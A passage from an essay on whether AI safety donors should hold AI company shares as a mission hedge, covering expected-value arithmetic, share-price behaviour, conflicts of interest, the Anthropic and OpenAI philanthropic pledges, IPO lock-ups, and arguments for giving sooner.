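where u is the good that one more dollar does, d is the return on AI shares minus the return on the index fund, and E means the average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when u and d tend to be high together. Here the lower average return costs 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 units and the covariance adds 0.9, so the net gain is 0.7.

The covariance turns negative if the money comes too late. Suppose fast progress leaves so little time for research that a dollar does only 0.5 units of good in that future. AI shares then do 0.6 units of good on average, compared with 0.9 for the index fund. With these returns, AI shares are better only if a dollar does at least 1.25 times as much good in the fast future as in the slow one.

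A large fund shouldn't put everything into AI shares even at the three-to-one ratio, because its first grants do more good than its last. If doubling its spending halves the good that one more dollar does, the fund should hold about 53% in AI shares and the rest in the index fund. If money were equally useful in both futures, the fund should hold no AI shares beyond those already in the index.

### When the shares don't follow the danger

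AI shares are a good hedge only if their price rises when safety work becomes more valuable. The price already reflects the progress that investors expect, so it may not rise unless progress exceeds those expectations. The price also depends on things like interest rates and competition. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts sharply forward, yet shares in Nvidia and several other AI companies fell that month. A few days of trading prove little, but they show that AI shares can fall even when forecasters expect AI to arrive sooner.

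The forum question *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises a more serious problem, which is that AI shares might collapse if advanced AI goes badly, when donations may be most valuable. For example, governments might shut down the companies after a disaster. The post also gives the counterargument that shares would most likely collapse because AI proved less powerful than expected, in which case safety work would matter less. Its writer doubts this, given the technical evidence.

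In the example, AI shares might sometimes fall to 20 cents in the fast future too. They would then do more good than the index fund only if they reached $2 in at least 74% of fast futures. That condition would be hard to meet if fast progress brought accidents and emergency laws.

### Whether buying shares funds the danger

As Roth Tran notes, buying a company's existing shares doesn't give the company money. But strong demand for its shares can help the company by raising the price at which it sells new shares later, or by making its executives' stock options more valuable.

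There seems to be no published estimate of this effect for AI companies. Roth Tran found little consensus about the size of the trade-offs in her model and concluded that foundations must judge each case separately. In the forum discussion *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, one contributor thought that even the largest charity was too small to change how strongly share prices respond to buying. Small investors probably drove up GameStop's share price, but it was a small company.

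As an invented example, suppose a donor's $1 million share purchase raises an AI company's total market value by $1 million, and the company sells new shares equal to 2% of its stock each year. The company then raises an extra $20,000 a year for as long as the donor holds the shares, or $200,000 over ten years. If a dollar of extra AI investment does a hundredth as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good, that $200,000 offsets the benefit of $2,000 of safety research. If the harm and good per dollar are equal, it offsets the benefit of $200,000 of safety research, a fifth of the original investment.

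The effect is much larger when a company sells shares directly to investors. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic itself sold 956 million of the 980 million shares in its initial public offering (IPO), so about $976 of every $1,000 that investors spent in the offering went to Anthropic, before fees.

### Judging a company one owns

A donor who owns AI shares also has a financial reason to want AI companies to succeed. For example, a fund with $1 billion in AI shares might consider a $10 million grant to campaign for a strict safety law. If the law would cut the shares' value by 20% and the grant has a 5% chance of getting it passed, the expected loss on the shares is $10 million, as much as the grant. Impartial trustees should count this as $10 million less for later grants, but real trustees may give it more weight or persuade themselves that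 the law is a bad idea.

The conflict can also affect people who own no shares. According to Transformer, Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have outside bodies review their safety claims, and that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has written that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. A reviewer might then rely on donations from people whose wealth depends on the review.

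Concentration in AI shares is another drawback. In the example, a fast period followed by a slow one would turn a dollar in AI shares into 40 cents, and a dollar in the index fund into $1.44. A donor who plans to hedge for decades has to limit that stake, or a single bad period may leave little to invest in the next.

A contributor to *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* considers AI safety one of the two most promising uses of mission hedging, but warns that hedgers give up the freedom to move between causes. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university with broad aims, for example, has no reason to hedge climate change with oil shares. Donors who haven't yet chosen between AI safety and malaria nets similarly have little reason to hedge with AI shares.

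### The wealth already pledged

Much of the money that might pay for AI safety is already in AI shares, though few of its owners chose them as a hedge. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Transformer valued the pledge at about $37.8 billion in March 2026. At the price set for Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, it was worth $112 billion, according to the Associated Press. The money available for charity nearly tripled while AI advanced quickly, as a mission hedge is supposed to do.

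In October, Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund that would own 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the debut valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which had not been published when Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* appeared. The fund needed stockholders' approval, and Anthropic had not said who would govern it or when it would pay out. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to go to the public good through the fund, the founders' pledge and a programme that matches employees' donations.

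The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has even more. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued its stake at about $130 billion. A later tax filing valued it at $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares (obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The stake has almost certainly gained value since.

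| Source of money | Value | What its owners say it is for |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | Charity, with no joint spending plan |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Possibly large grants, or payments to groups such as displaced workers |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Curing diseases, AI resilience, jobs and communities |

Little of this money is reserved for AI safety. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will keep its safety research inside the company and use the new fund for other kinds of giving. The OpenAI Foundation has committed a combined $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. Taylor lists AI model safety in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* as one of three initial areas within resilience, alongside biosecurity and the effects of AI on children.

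The foundation also has the conflict of interest described above, on a very large scale. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI and appoints the company's board. Bret Taylor has chaired both boards, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the resilience programme. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and may bring a more independent view.

### Rich on paper

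Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day 17% above their offer price of $83. They fell by as much as 10% before the market opened the next morning, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The founders can't sell most of their shares for 365 days, until November 2027. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was that same month. If he is right, most of the founders' pledge, the largest in the field, will be unavailable in the year before automated coders arrive, when it might do the most good.

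Employees have more freedom to sell. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. These rules are meant to prevent insider trading, but they also prevent donors from selling quickly in response to alarming news about AI.

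Many insiders will also become free to sell at the same time. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, published before the final pricing, describes a schedule under which up to three billion shares could become sellable on one day in 2027. That is about three times as many as Anthropic and its shareholders sold in the offering. If a large fraction of the owners sold at once, the price could fall and each would have less to give.

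Donors with ready cash can partly make up for these delays by funding urgent work now and leaving later work to people who can't yet sell their AI shares.

### Giving before the flood

Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, made a related argument in December 2025. As Transformer summarises it, if a donor knows that a lot of money will reach their favourite charities next year, their own donation does more good now than later. The new donors will fund the best remaining projects, leaving less good ones for anyone who gives after them. Kaufman said he would probably follow this reasoning in his own giving.

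Even a small chance of a flood of funding can be reason enough to give now. Suppose total spending on a cause will either double next year or stay the same, and doubling it halves the good that one more dollar does. By the waiting test, a donor who can earn 5% by investing for a year should give now if the chance of doubling is above about 10%, even if the opportunity is certain to stay open.

The pledges could double spending on AI safety. Together they are worth about $354 billion. If the donors spent 5% of that each year and a tenth of the spending went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.8 billion more a year, roughly what philanthropists expect to give it in 2026.

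Kaufman's argument is strongest for work that helps the field use donations that arrive later. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth and has raised investment to stock up on the cheap phones its recipients need. An AI safety donor might similarly pay to train researchers or grant-makers before the large donations arrive. The argument is weaker for groups that campaign to slow AI down, because if AI company employees avoid funding them, these groups will be as short of money next year as they are now.

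Charities that prepare for large donations take a risk, because the money may not come. Some charities had counted on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation when FTX collapsed, and some had to return money they had already received. Kaufman thinks charities could keep what Anthropic employees gave them even if the AI industry collapsed, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. But a charity that hires staff because of a pledge could still be unable to pay them if the pledged money doesn't arrive.

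Expected donations from other AI shareholders also weaken the case for hedging. If AI advances fast, everyone who owns AI shares will be richer, and their donations will reduce the good that an outside donor's money can do. Suppose this doubles spending on AI safety in the fast future, so that a dollar spent there does 1.5 units of good instead of 3. AI shares then do 1.6 units of good on average, and the index fund does 1.5. If spending triples, the index fund does better, with 1.2 units to 1.1. A donor outside the industry therefore has much less reason to buy AI shares than the simple example suggests, unless they want to fund work that the industry's donors will avoid.

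### How fast the money can be spent well

Past technology fortunes have mostly been slow to reach charities. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects AI donors to feel more urgency because they see great danger and great promise in what they are building. Adam Nash, who runs a company that manages donor-advised funds, says that people who work in AI are already giving. But money may stay in such a fund for years before it reaches a charity.

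Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, warns that spending so much is hard and does not happen automatically. To give away $112 billion in ten years, the Anthropic founders would have to spend $11.2 billion a year, while Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion in total since 2014. If each new grant-maker can direct $30 million a year, as a Coefficient grant-maker estimated, the founders would need about 370 new grant-makers.

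The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent slowly. In 2025 it granted about $41 million, or 0.02% of what it owned at the end of the year. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, but that is still only 0.6%. It isn't a private foundation, so it doesn't have to follow the 5% payout rule. If it did, it would have to spend more than $8 billion a year.

Slow spending may be better than careless spending, but it weakens Kaufman's argument. If total spending on AI safety takes 20 years to double, the good done by one more dollar falls by about 3.4% a year, which a 5% return more than offsets. At that return, the influx of money is itself a reason to give now only if it doubles spending within about 14 years.
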